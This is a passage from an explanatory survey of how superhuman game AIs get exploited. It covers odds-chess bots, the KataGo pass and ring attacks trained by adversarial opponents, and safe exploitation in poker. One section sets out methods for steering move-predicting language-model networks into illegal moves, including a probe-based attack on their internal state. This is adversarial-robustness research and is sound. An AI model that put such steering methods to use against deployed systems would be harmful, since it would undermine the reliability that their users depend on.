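Nakamura was the world number two when he lost 14–2 to LeelaKnightOdds at knight odds, as McShane notes. Kaufman told Guier (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, that Nakamura had done much better than other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games without a win. Nakamura had not prepared any openings, talked throughout, and may have resigned some games early.

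Kaufman guessed that the match would be about even at a 10+5 time control. Another participant objected that this implied a gain of 338 Elo points from the extra time, which seemed far too much. Kaufman agreed and estimated the gain at roughly 200 points. He still thought a longer match might be close, because the early resignations had exaggerated the score.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes games in which humans played the bot at a slow time control. The humans competed for prize money and sat together in a chess club, which ruled out secret computer help. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while the bot moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. The rook-odds players had an average FIDE (international chess federation) rating of 2166. The bot's performance rating, meaning the rating that would normally produce its results against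 those players, was 2321. In blitz against top-50 grandmasters with an average rating of 2714, its performance rating was 2909.

Leela Chess Zero puts the effect of the humans' extra time at about 600 rating points, compared with roughly 500 in ordinary chess, and suggests that odds games increase the effect, but the evidence for this increase is weak. Twelve of the 17 rook-odds players were aged 12 to 23, and their ratings probably lagged behind their real strength. The bot also lets weaker players take early draws by repetition, which lowers its performance against them. Against the stronger players in Jerusalem it performed at 2417, which reduces the estimated effect to 492 points.

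Traps are much less effective when the victim has more time to find the right reply. Most of the bot's wins in Jerusalem came from complicated tactics that a master can usually find with enough time. Each extra minute makes the bot's model of a hasty human less accurate. The bot compensates by setting many problems in a row. No human beat it with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some lost with 90–92%.

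Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which a bot gave up its queen in return for the opponent's knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first eligible titled player to achieve a winning score over 30 consecutive games. The bot had scored over 86% in about 300 games against strong players at 3+0 (three minutes per player, with no time added) and similar speeds, so he allowed 3+1, which adds one second per move. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second added over a minute to a player's starting three minutes.

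The bot performed at about 2582 on the FIDE blitz scale, 2860 on Lichess's and 3036 on Chess.com's in more than 400 games at 3+1 against international masters, grandmasters and one player of similar strength. Its performance had been over 100 points higher at the faster speeds, but many players had also had more practice against it by the time they played the slower games. The grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize with a total score of 20–14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. A second challenge, in which the bot starts without its knights, opened at 3+0 on 21 March 2026.

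### How people beat the bots

The five human winners at rook odds in Jerusalem simplified into winning endgames. This removes the complications the bot depends on, but it is hard to do quickly. Kaufman noticed in the 2026 challenge that the bot often headed for closed positions in which the human could not make progress without giving material back. Players also failed to win endgames when they were "only" about a piece ahead. So as well as creating complications, the bots exploit people's difficulty in finishing a won game under time pressure.

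Practice helps, although a player may need a lot of it. Xiong said his many one-minute games against the queen-odds bot were useful preparation. The grandmaster David Paravyan played well over a hundred blitz games at knight odds before he won one.

A player with the username ArnieChipmunk looked for a weakness in the openings of the Leela knight-odds bot. He explains in *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* that the bot follows ordinary opening theory, which works well when the position stays closed but is risky in sharp, open lines. He chose the Philidor Countergambit, which begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.d4 f5 and has a terrible reputation in normal chess. The bot went into a line in which Black sacrifices a rook, an idea of the nineteenth-century champion Paul Morphy. ArnieChipmunk lost the first few attempts and eventually won. Like the people who replayed their wins against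 Crafty, he succeeded without a copy of the bot, by patiently playing an opponent that repeated the same opening.

Draws are easier to get. The bot treats its opponent as strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often repeats moves when the opening has gone badly. Pablo Restrepo, a forum member with a Lichess rating of about 2080, used the old method of locking the pawns. In one game at rook odds, he mostly moved his king back and forth between two squares while the bot shuffled its pieces, and they drew on move 125. He drew five of his 14 games and lost the other nine, scoring 2.5 points. Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, had scored 4.5 points over the same number of games.

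### Steering a model into illegal moves

The players and engines discussed so far had the rules of chess, but some language-model researchers train networks only on lists of moves to see whether they learn the rules. Such a network predicts the next move in a game much as a chatbot predicts the next word, and it can produce an illegal move.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested 24 of these networks. On ordinary test games, those trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then had an opponent play White against each network from 1,000 openings. The opponent's moves had to be legal but not good, and it succeeded if the network replied with an illegal move.

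They compared five ways of choosing White's move:

- **Illegal-move search** tries every legal move and looks up the probability the network gives to its likeliest illegal reply. It plays the move for which this is highest.
- **Board confusion** uses a small extra program, called a probe, that reads the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. It plays the move after which the probe is most wrong.
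- **Least expected** plays the legal move that the network considers least likely.
- **Random** plays any legal move.
- **Most expected** plays the legal move that the network considers most likely, so the game stays on familiar ground.

Illegal-move search was the most successful method, and it succeeded nearly every time against most of the networks. The table shows two networks trained simply to predict the next move. The first learned from 10 million random games, and games against it started from openings in its training data. The second learned from 16 million human games on Lichess, and games against it started after 60 random moves, 30 by each side.

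| White's method | Trained on random games | Trained on human games |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move search | 97.2% | 86.4% |
| Board confusion | 54.1% | 24.5% |
| Least expected | 51.6% | 37.4% |
| Random | 67.3% | 49.5% |
| Most expected | 17.2% | 35.1% |

The least expected moves did no better than random ones. Board confusion has deeper access than illegal-move search, because it uses a probe to read the network's internal activity rather than only its output probabilities, but this did not help much. Balogh and Jelasity found that the networks made little use of the information the probe read, so a position that confused the probe often left the network's choice of move unaffected.

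The network trained on human games had looked much safer in familiar openings, where illegal-move search succeeded just under 39% of the time and random moves 10.7%. Balogh and Jelasity think it had learned to predict good moves, which kept its games close to those it had seen. The random openings removed that protection. Some failures were simply due to game length. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many networks became unreliable as soon as a game passed that point.

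Making the networks less predictable did not protect them. When the researchers had them choose at random among their four most likely moves, weighted by probability, illegal-move search succeeded against the network trained on human games 65% of the time in familiar openings. But this network also failed in 62% of games when White played the most expected moves, so the random choice probably caused most of the errors. The network trained on random games gives clearer evidence of steering, because it failed in 32% of games against the most expected moves and 96% against illegal-move search, even though the search was designed for a victim that always plays its most likely move. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the search leads networks into whole regions of the game that they model poorly, where many of their likely replies are wrong.

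## How did weak Go players beat a superhuman Go program?

KataGo is an open-source Go program that normally plays far better than any human. In 2022 Wang and colleagues trained opponent programs that found two ways to beat it. One opponent gets KataGo to pass when passing loses the game. The other gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it wrongly evaluates as safe and fails to defend.

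### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A point that touches two stones of the same group still counts as one liberty. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board.

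Players call a group dead if its owner can no longer save it. Human players rarely capture dead stones, because they can agree at the end of the game which ones to remove.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores its stones on the board plus the empty areas that touch only those stones. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Programs can't negotiate over dead stones, so computer games use a fixed procedure called the Tromp-Taylor rules. KataGo's version removes a stone only if it could not survive even if its owner had unlimited extra moves. An empty area that touches remaining stones of both colours counts for neither player.

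### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. It learned both from self-play. Before each move, KataGo also runs the same standard search that the Leela chess bots first used. At each step along a line of play, this search takes the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

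Here V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions examined after c, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. P(c) is the probability the network gives to c, n(c) is the number of visits to c, N is the total number of visits to all the moves available in that position, and α is a constant. The first term is larger for moves with good results so far, and the second shrinks as a move gets more visits. KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

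Without search, KataGo is about as strong as one of the top 100 European players. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move, and that at 512 visits it is over 600 rating points ahead of the best human. They made these estimates by comparing KataGo with ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

### Training the opponents

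In the training method, called victim-play, an opponent plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent learns only from its own moves, because it is trained to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. Its small network starts with random weights and takes nearly 50 times less computation to run than KataGo's.

Such an opponent loses almost every game at first, so it learns very little from the results alone. But the researchers adapted KataGo's training software, which also trains the network to predict other things, such as who will own each point at the end of the game. The opponent can learn to predict these from games it loses.

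The opponent searches 600 positions before each move. On its own turns in the search, it uses the rule above. On KataGo's turns, it runs only KataGo's network, as Timbers and colleagues' Go opponent does, and samples a reply from the network's move probabilities. This requires gray-box access to KataGo.

Simulating KataGo's search as well would multiply the computation by the number of KataGo's visits, and the version without search was usually good enough. The ring-building opponent lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits per move, and in five of those losses it had reached a winning position but failed to keep it. When the researchers returned to these five positions and added search to the simulated KataGo, the opponent found the right move in three of them with 100 visits and in all five with 100,000.

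The researchers also raised the difficulty in stages. The ring-building opponent first played 11 successive versions of KataGo's network, from an early one to the strongest, all playing without search. It then played the strongest version using search with 2 visits per move, then 4, 8 and so on up to 131,072. It advanced to the next stage once it was winning more than half its games, or three-quarters in the later stages.

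### The passing trick

The passing opponent secures one corner and scatters a few weak stones across the rest of the board, which it lets KataGo take. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes instead. The opponent then passes too, which ends the game. The opponent scores its corner, but KataGo gets no points for the empty areas that touch the scattered stones.

The trained opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo with KataGo's search turned off. Training it took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

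In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last stone, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% every time. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points but lost by about 86 one move later. Wang and colleagues suspect that such positions were very different from those KataGo had encountered in self-play. When playing without search, an earlier version of the network, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, lost every game to a program that placed its stones at random.

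A little search almost eliminates the problem, because the trap is only one move deep. If KataGo considers passing and then looks at the opponent's pass in reply, the game ends in that line of search and the rules give the exact score. The passing opponent still won 88% of games against KataGo at 8 visits when it modelled KataGo's search exactly, but only 8% at 16 visits, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more.

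Many Go players thought the trick exploited the scoring rules rather than KataGo. In the online discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, they pointed out that KataGo would have won under human rules, and several argued that it had been playing the game it was trained for. One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under several sets of rules and receives the current rules as an input. The researchers had also turned off the optional settings that make KataGo pass early for human players' convenience. One critic worked out that KataGo would have lost these positions under its training rules too, and withdrew his claim that it had trained under different rules.

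The passing trick therefore exploits a real error in KataGo's network, but the error has little practical importance. People seldom run KataGo with so little search, and the error doesn't change the result against a human who agrees to remove the dead stones.

### The ring attack

The researchers next patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The passing opponent then lost every game. A new opponent, trained against the patched version, learned what the researchers call the cyclic attack.

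*Game analysis*, from FAR AI, the research organisation behind much of the project, follows one game. The opponent, playing White, began with poor moves, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the opponent started to build a small group in KataGo's area that any good player would consider dead. KataGo surrounded the group with stones that eventually joined into a ring. From move 74 the opponent slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. It played elsewhere, lost the ring, and lost the game by 83.5 points.

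The opponent also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. In other tests, however, the opponent also won less often as KataGo searched more.

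The games without the patch matter because the patch created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whichever side plays first loses its stones, and a program that isn't allowed to pass has to play. Another opponent learned to set up these standoffs against the patched KataGo, but it lost to the unpatched version. The ring attack worked about equally well on both versions, winning 95.7% of games against the patched version at 4,096 visits.

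Training the attack took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and over 100 times as much as the passing trick. The opponent played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had, but much of the compute went to running KataGo's search in the later games. A version trained with 7.6% as much compute as KataGo already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

After about 220 million training steps, the opponent was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search, by luring it into building a big group that was short of liberties and often not a ring. This hardly ever worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. By about 270 million steps the opponent mostly used rings, but it took nearly 500 million steps to beat KataGo with search consistently, after it had learned to make the danger harder to see in advance.

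### Why KataGo stays confident until just before the capture

In a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game that FAR AI describes, it fell from 91% at move 248 to under 1% at move 250, then rose back above 99% at move 254. It went up and down again before the opponent captured the ring at move 273.

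David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks the network miscounts the ring's liberties, as he explains in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of the network passes information from a point on the board only to the points next to it, so information from the far end of a group has to travel through many layers. A simple way to count liberties is for each stone to pass along the number found so far, plus any of its own. This gives the right total for a line of stones, because the count stops at the ends. In a ring, though, the count can keep going round and add the same liberties again, so a ring with 10 liberties might seem to have 20 after two laps and 30 after three.

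The network could learn a more complicated method that handles rings, but training rarely rewarded it for doing so. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games.

There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. Editing the position to break the ring usually corrects KataGo's judgement, even when KataGo's stones still surround the same group. Wang and colleagues broke the ring by changing single stones, without affecting which groups were safe or what the best move was. The edits produced large differences in a few parts of the network's 26th layer.

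The evidence for miscounting is weaker. KataGo's network receives liberty counts as part of its input, which should make this mistake less likely. Wu said he was over 70% confident in the general explanation. When a forum member in RobertJasiek's thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* asked how he could know what the network had learned, Wu agreed that the explanation was "definitely" not proven.

Search does not correct the error quickly because it relies on the same network. The network rates the position as won whether KataGo saves the ring or plays elsewhere, so the search finds a difference only when it follows a line to the capture, or close to it. The network is also unlikely to suggest the moves that lead there, because it rates the ring as safe.

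More search helps when the capture is close. The researchers went back to KataGo's last chance to win in each of ten games it had lost using 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the opponent adapted as it trained against deeper searches, and the gap between KataGo's last chance and the capture grew. The gap averaged 6.4 moves in an earlier version's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 in the finished version's wins against ten million visits. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move every time.

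### The opponent is not a better Go player

Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat the ring-building opponent by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He beat the passing opponent by more than 250 points in each of two games, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. The ring-building opponent also played over 2,300 games in a month on KGS, a public Go server, and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. The results form a cycle: novices can beat these opponents, the opponents beat KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat novices. Wang and colleagues look for such a cycle as a sign of exploitation. The ring-building opponent chose its moves as if it were facing KataGo, so it might have done somewhat better with a victim model suited to humans.

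Some weaker versions of KataGo were harder to exploit, too. As training went on, the ring-building opponent won less often against a very early KataGo network. From a sample of games, the team's Go expert concluded that this network made many unnecessary defensive moves when ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of those moves happened to save the group. The expert judged that the network was no better at detecting the trap.

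Wu told Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### Other programs, and a human who did it by hand

The researchers tested the ring-building opponent against two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, even though it was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves. These rates are low, but a human who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the top 250 or so players.

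The other programs seem to share KataGo's weakness but play different moves leading up to it. When Wu tried ring positions on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, both programs misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. According to the research team, a video showed two strong Chinese programs, FineArt and Golaxy, making similar errors. Another program may disrupt the plan of an opponent that has learned how KataGo usually plays, simply by choosing a different move, even if it doesn't detect the danger.

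Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the opponent's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. He is a strong amateur, not a weak player, but well below the professionals whom these programs normally beat. His method was to:

1. Build a small group inside the program's area and let the program surround it, so that its stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring loosely from outside.
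3. Close in and make the capture certain before the program defends.

He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. In the other game he captured the ring but still lost on points. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A top human with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. He had no computer help during these games.

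Other people have since used the attack on ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. One participant in RobertJasiek's thread mentioned that a 5-kyu player, an ordinary club-level amateur, had reported succeeding with it. The attack still takes some skill. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* includes a recipe for it, with a warning that most readers probably couldn't make it work.

### Do the rules or gray-box access explain the result?

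The objection about scoring doesn't apply to the ring attack, because the opponent wins by capturing a large group, which also decides the game under human rules. Pelrine played on KGS under the server's normal conditions for human players.

A more serious objection is that the opponent had gray-box access to KataGo. It played about a million training games and could query KataGo's network for its reply in any position. No human player prepares like that, and a company could prevent it by keeping its program private. But Pelrine needed only the records of earlier games, and the opponent won some games against programs it had not trained against. Someone could therefore find a weakness in a public program and use it against a private one that learned in a similar way.

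Access mattered much more for discovering the attack. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019 without finding a reliable way to beat it. Wu recalls that people knew by about 2020 or 2021 that Go programs misjudged rings. They treated this as a rare curiosity because nobody knew that a player could create such a position in almost every game. The researchers did not know about the weakness when they began, and their adversarial program found both the error and a way to trigger it.

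Some readers of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* thought that saying humans had beaten KataGo was misleading, because a computer had found the method. The post's author compared the humans to chess players who prepare with an engine and then win with what they have learned. Either way, a person could understand the moves that beat KataGo and play them unaided.

Another criticism was that the result should have surprised nobody, because textbooks on multi-agent systems already explain that simple self-play can leave a program exploitable. The researchers replied that most of the machine-learning experts they had consulted beforehand expected the attack to fail. The weakness also proved hard to remove. KataGo's developers began training the program on ring positions in December 2022, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new opponents that reliably beat the defended programs (*Can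 Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2025).

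## What does an exploiter risk by departing from safe play?

The opponents that beat KataGo lost to novices, because their strategies depended on one victim's mistakes. An opponent that gives up the guarantee of equilibrium play to earn more takes a risk, because its model of the victim may be wrong or the victim may change its play.

### The price in rock-paper-scissors

Always playing paper earns an average of 0.25 per round against the earlier victim, who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If the victim switches to always playing scissors, the exploiter loses 1 per round.

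The opponent can reduce both its possible gain and its possible loss by playing paper with probability w and the equilibrium strategy the rest of the time. The equilibrium part averages 0 against any strategy, so the mixture earns 0.25w on average from the victim's habit and loses w if the victim switches to scissors. With w = 0.2, the opponent earns 0.05 and risks losing 0.2.

The risk is four times the gain for every w. Suppose the opponent believes that the victim will keep its habit with probability c and will otherwise switch to scissors. Its average result is

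w × (0.25c − (1 − c)) = w × (1.25c − 1)

which is positive only if c is above 0.8. Mixing in safe play makes the bet smaller, but the opponent still has to be more than 80% sure.

The opponent can earn more for the same maximum loss by never playing scissors, which does worst against this victim. Playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third earns 0.167 per round and can lose at most 0.333. The simple mixture with the same maximum loss earns only 0.083.

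Some games don't offer this improvement. One is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) considers a player who follows a prediction with weight λ and plays the equilibrium otherwise. The player falls 1 − λ short of the best possible result if the prediction is right, and 1 + λ short if it is exactly wrong. The paper proves that no strategy can reduce one of these shortfalls without increasing the other.

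### Why poker programs remained exploitable

Playing safe is harder in large games, because nobody has an exact equilibrium strategy to play. The competition version of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, for example, has over 10^160 decision points. Each player has two private cards and shares five others, which appear over four betting rounds. Players can fold, call or raise by almost any amount, and if nobody folds, they reveal their cards in a showdown.

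The best programs of the mid-2010s solved a simplified version of the game that treated groups of similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes, such as the size of the pot or all of a player's chips. During a real hand, they treated an unfamiliar bet as a similar one from the simplified game. Their strategies were close to equilibrium in the simplified game, but a real opponent could exploit any difference between hands or bet sizes that the simplification ignored.

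Researchers needed a way to measure the damage. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, had sped up the exact calculation enough to use it in limit hold'em, but no-limit was far too big. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a rough substitute called local best response. It requires gray-box access to the victim. Before each of its own moves, the method does the following:

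1. It uses the victim's earlier bets and Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the victim is to hold each possible hand.
2. For each bet it could make, it calculates how often the victim would fold and which hands the victim would keep.
3. It estimates the average result of each option, assuming that nobody bets again after the victim's reply.
4. It plays the option with the best estimate, or folds if they are all negative.

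If the pot is P and the opponent can check for free, the estimate for a bet of b is

f × P + (1 − f) × (q(P + b) − (1 − q)b)

where f is the chance that the victim folds and q is the opponent's chance of winning if the victim calls. Suppose the pot is 10, the opponent bets 10, the victim folds 60% of the time, and the opponent wins 30% of the hands in which the victim calls. The bet is worth 5.6. If the opponent would win half the time by checking to the end, checking is worth 5, so it should bet and take advantage of the victim's folding.

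Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs and one large program that did not group cards. The table shows how much each lost, in big blinds per hand, when local best response only checked or called in the first two betting rounds.

| Victim | Against pot-sized and all-in bets | Against 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4.04 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3.85 | 4.68 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4.02 | 3.76 |
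| Act1 2016 | 2.60 | 3.30 |
| Program without card grouping | −0.54 (a win) | 2.40 |

Against local best response, all four competition programs lost more than four times the 0.75 big blinds per hand that a player loses by folding every hand. This weakness did not show in their competition results. Less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three programs of 2016 in their matches with each other, and Slumbot had beaten Act1, although Act1 lost less to local best response. *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a later poker program, notes that two programs can tie head to head and still differ greatly in exploitability.

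Most of the losses in Lisý and Bowling's tests occurred even when the opponent used only pot-sized and all-in bets, which the programs' simplified games almost always included. Lisý and Bowling therefore attribute more of the damage to card grouping than to the replacement of unfamiliar bets, the explanation given in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). Bet sizes matter too. The program without card grouping beat local best response when the bets were familiar and lost heavily when they were not.

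Local best response also missed a weakness in that program. With the familiar bets, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, while an exact best response would have won 0.09. A program that beats local best response is therefore not necessarily safe. Timbers and colleagues' trained opponent won less from a reconstruction of Slumbot than local best response had won from the original, so it did not raise the known lower bound on Slumbot's exploitability.

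Brown and Sandholm's *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* presents a better way to deal with unfamiliar bets. The program solves the rest of the hand again with the actual bet included, and repeats this as the hand goes on. This made the program far less exploitable, and the method was a key part of Libratus, the first program to defeat top human players at two-player no-limit hold'em.

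### Restricted Nash response

An opponent with a reasonable but imperfect model of its victim needs a strategy between best response and equilibrium. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, give the example of a player who has studied an older version of a program. The player might expect the new version to play 75% of hands in the same way, without knowing anything about the other 25%. Their method, restricted Nash response, treats this belief as the rules of a new game:

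1. Build a model of the victim from its past play.
2. Choose a probability p that reflects how far to trust the model.
3. Add a hidden random event at the start of each hand. With probability p the victim has to follow the model, and otherwise it can play however it likes.
4. Find an equilibrium of this new game and use the opponent's half of it.

If p is 0, the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if p is 1, it is a best response to the model. For values in between, the opponent prepares for a victim that usually follows the model but sometimes does whatever would hurt the opponent most.

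In the rock-paper-scissors example, the solution is the equilibrium strategy when p is below 2/3 and always playing paper when p is above 8/9. Between these values, including at 75%, it is to play paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. Johanson and colleagues prove that, in general, no strategy earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response unless it is also more exploitable.

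They tested the method in limit hold'em, playing each counter-strategy against its target and seven other programs. They chose p so that each restricted response would be exploitable for about 100 thousandths of a bet per hand in a simplified version of the game. The table shows winnings in thousandths of a bet per hand. The averages for the other seven programs were calculated from the published results.

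| Target | Best response: target / others | Restricted response: target / others | Near-equilibrium program: target / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 / −472 | 582 / 7 | 93 / 51 |
| A80 | 1,048 / −318 | 293 / 11 | 41 / 58 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 | 36 / 59 |

The best responses did very badly against programs they had not trained for. A60 was a failed experiment that lost to the near-equilibrium program, but it beat every best response aimed at a different program. The restricted responses gave up much of the gain against the weakest targets but avoided most of these losses. Against the other programs, all three still earned less on average than the near-equilibrium program.

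Johanson and colleagues then built a player that switched between four counter-strategies depending on which was winning. They tested it against two competition programs that had not been used to prepare it. The version using restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program did, while the version using best responses did poorly. This suggests that restricted responses can exploit weaknesses that several programs share.

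The method still relies on the model where data are scarce. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, tested it against a slightly over-aggressive program. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the counter-strategy more exploitable and also less profitable against the real program. Even a million games of the program playing itself did not help, because they left out many situations that a counter-strategy brings about. In those situations, the model predicted a call by default. Johanson and Bowling's improved method sets p separately for each decision, according to how much confidence the data justify there.

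### When exploitation carries no risk

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent has to take a risk to earn anything, but in some games a player can make mistakes that lose even against safe play. For example, a poker player who folds the best possible hand loses money to an opponent who is playing safe.

*Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012) calls strategies with such mistakes "gifts". An exploiter that has received gifts can risk the value of those gifts and still expect to do at least as well over the match as the equilibrium guarantees.

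Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth sign, a blank, that lost to the other three. A victim who shows a blank while the opponent is playing the equilibrium strategy gives away 1 point. The opponent can then play paper for one round. At worst it loses that point and returns to 0, which safe play guaranteed. If paper wins, it can risk more next time. In general, the opponent keeps a running total of what the victim has given away and never plays a strategy exploitable for more than that total. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes such methods as best responses to a model under a safety limit that changes during the match.

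The total must exclude gains from luck. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that plays the equilibrium strategy wins a third of its rounds by chance. If it played paper after every such win, a victim who knew this would play scissors, and the opponent would lose a third of a point on average over the two rounds.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) reports that researchers had earlier conjectured that no method could exploit a victim without risking the value of the game. The paper extends safe exploitation to players who have only an approximate equilibrium strategy, guaranteeing that exploitation will not lower the worst-case result of their starting strategy. For a program like Hyperborean, that worst case was already a loss of at least five big blinds per hand.

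### Measuring the risk before playing

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, July 2026) presents a method that sets a limit on the exploiter's risk and checks every strategy against that limit before use. Li and Huang tested it in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds, in matches of 800 hands against 24 computer-generated victims. Half of the victims played the equilibrium strategy except for one or two blunders, and the others deviated from it slightly throughout the game.

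The opponent begins with the equilibrium strategy and counts how often the victim takes each action in 12 types of situation. At six points in the match, it compares these frequencies with equilibrium play, and treats a difference as real only if the whole range of plausible values lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. It then builds a model from the smallest deviation that fits the data and calculates restricted responses for several values of p. It calculates exactly how much a perfect adversary could win against each response, and plays a response only if that amount is at most 0.15 chips per hand.

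The table compares each method's average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the match with the exploitability of the most exploitable strategy it used.

| Method | Gain per hand | Worst exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with a perfect model | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Random choice between best response to the learned model and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
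| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The new method earned about 18% as much as the opponent with a perfect model, at about 2.5% of that opponent's worst-case risk. It profited reliably from 13 of the 24 victims. The restricted response with a fixed p earned almost as much, so adjusting p added little. The check's advantage is that it enforces the limit. In a test on six of the victims, fixing p at 0.7 produced strategies exploitable for up to 0.248.

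A victim can also set a trap for the exploiter. Manheim gives the example of slow play in poker, where a player with a strong hand bets little to draw more money from others. Li and Huang tested a victim that first showed an obvious weakness and then played a best response as soon as the opponent tried to exploit it. The opponent with the limit lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, while a version without it lost 1.25. Against a victim that played a best response throughout, the version without the limit lost 1.79 per hand. The limit holds even if the victim adapts during play, because it is calculated without assuming how the victim will behave. It applies to average results, so the opponent can still lose more than 0.15 chips on a single hand.

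This protection depends on calculating a best response exactly, which is possible in Leduc but not in full no-limit hold'em. Local best response gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so it can't be used to confirm that a strategy is within the limit.

The method is also slow to act. In separate tests with the 12 victims that deviated slightly, it tried to exploit one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In a version of Leduc with more cards, three victims made blunders from which a perfectly informed opponent could have won at least 1.3 chips per hand. The method earned nothing from them in 800 hands, because the situations in which they blundered came up too rarely for it to confirm the mistakes.

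### The cost of learning about the victim

Waiting for more hands doesn't always help, because a player who folds shows no cards. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) shows how these hidden cards can mislead an opponent that learns only from showdowns.

Suppose the opponent makes a final bet 1,000 times, and the victim has a strong hand 500 times and a weak hand 500 times. The victim calls with 400 of the strong hands and 100 of the weak ones. The victim shows its cards only when it calls, so an opponent that looked only at those hands would conclude that the victim never folds. If the opponent knows how often the victim has each type of hand, it can subtract the calls from the totals and find that the victim folds 20% of its strong hands and 80% of its weak ones.

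The subtraction works only if every hand the victim doesn't fold reaches a showdown. When more betting could follow, the opponent may have to check or call to the end in hands it would normally play differently. This can cost the opponent money and make it more exploitable while it is still collecting data.

Guo calculates how often the opponent can reach a given decision while keeping its worst-case loss within a chosen limit. A higher limit may let it reach that decision more often, but each further increase helps no more than the last. The number of hands it needs is roughly inversely proportional to how often it can make the observation, and halving the margin of error takes about four times as many hands. In one simulation of a million hands against a victim that folded too often in the last betting round, safe probing raised the guaranteed gain by about 43%.

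## Is a victim that keeps learning safer?

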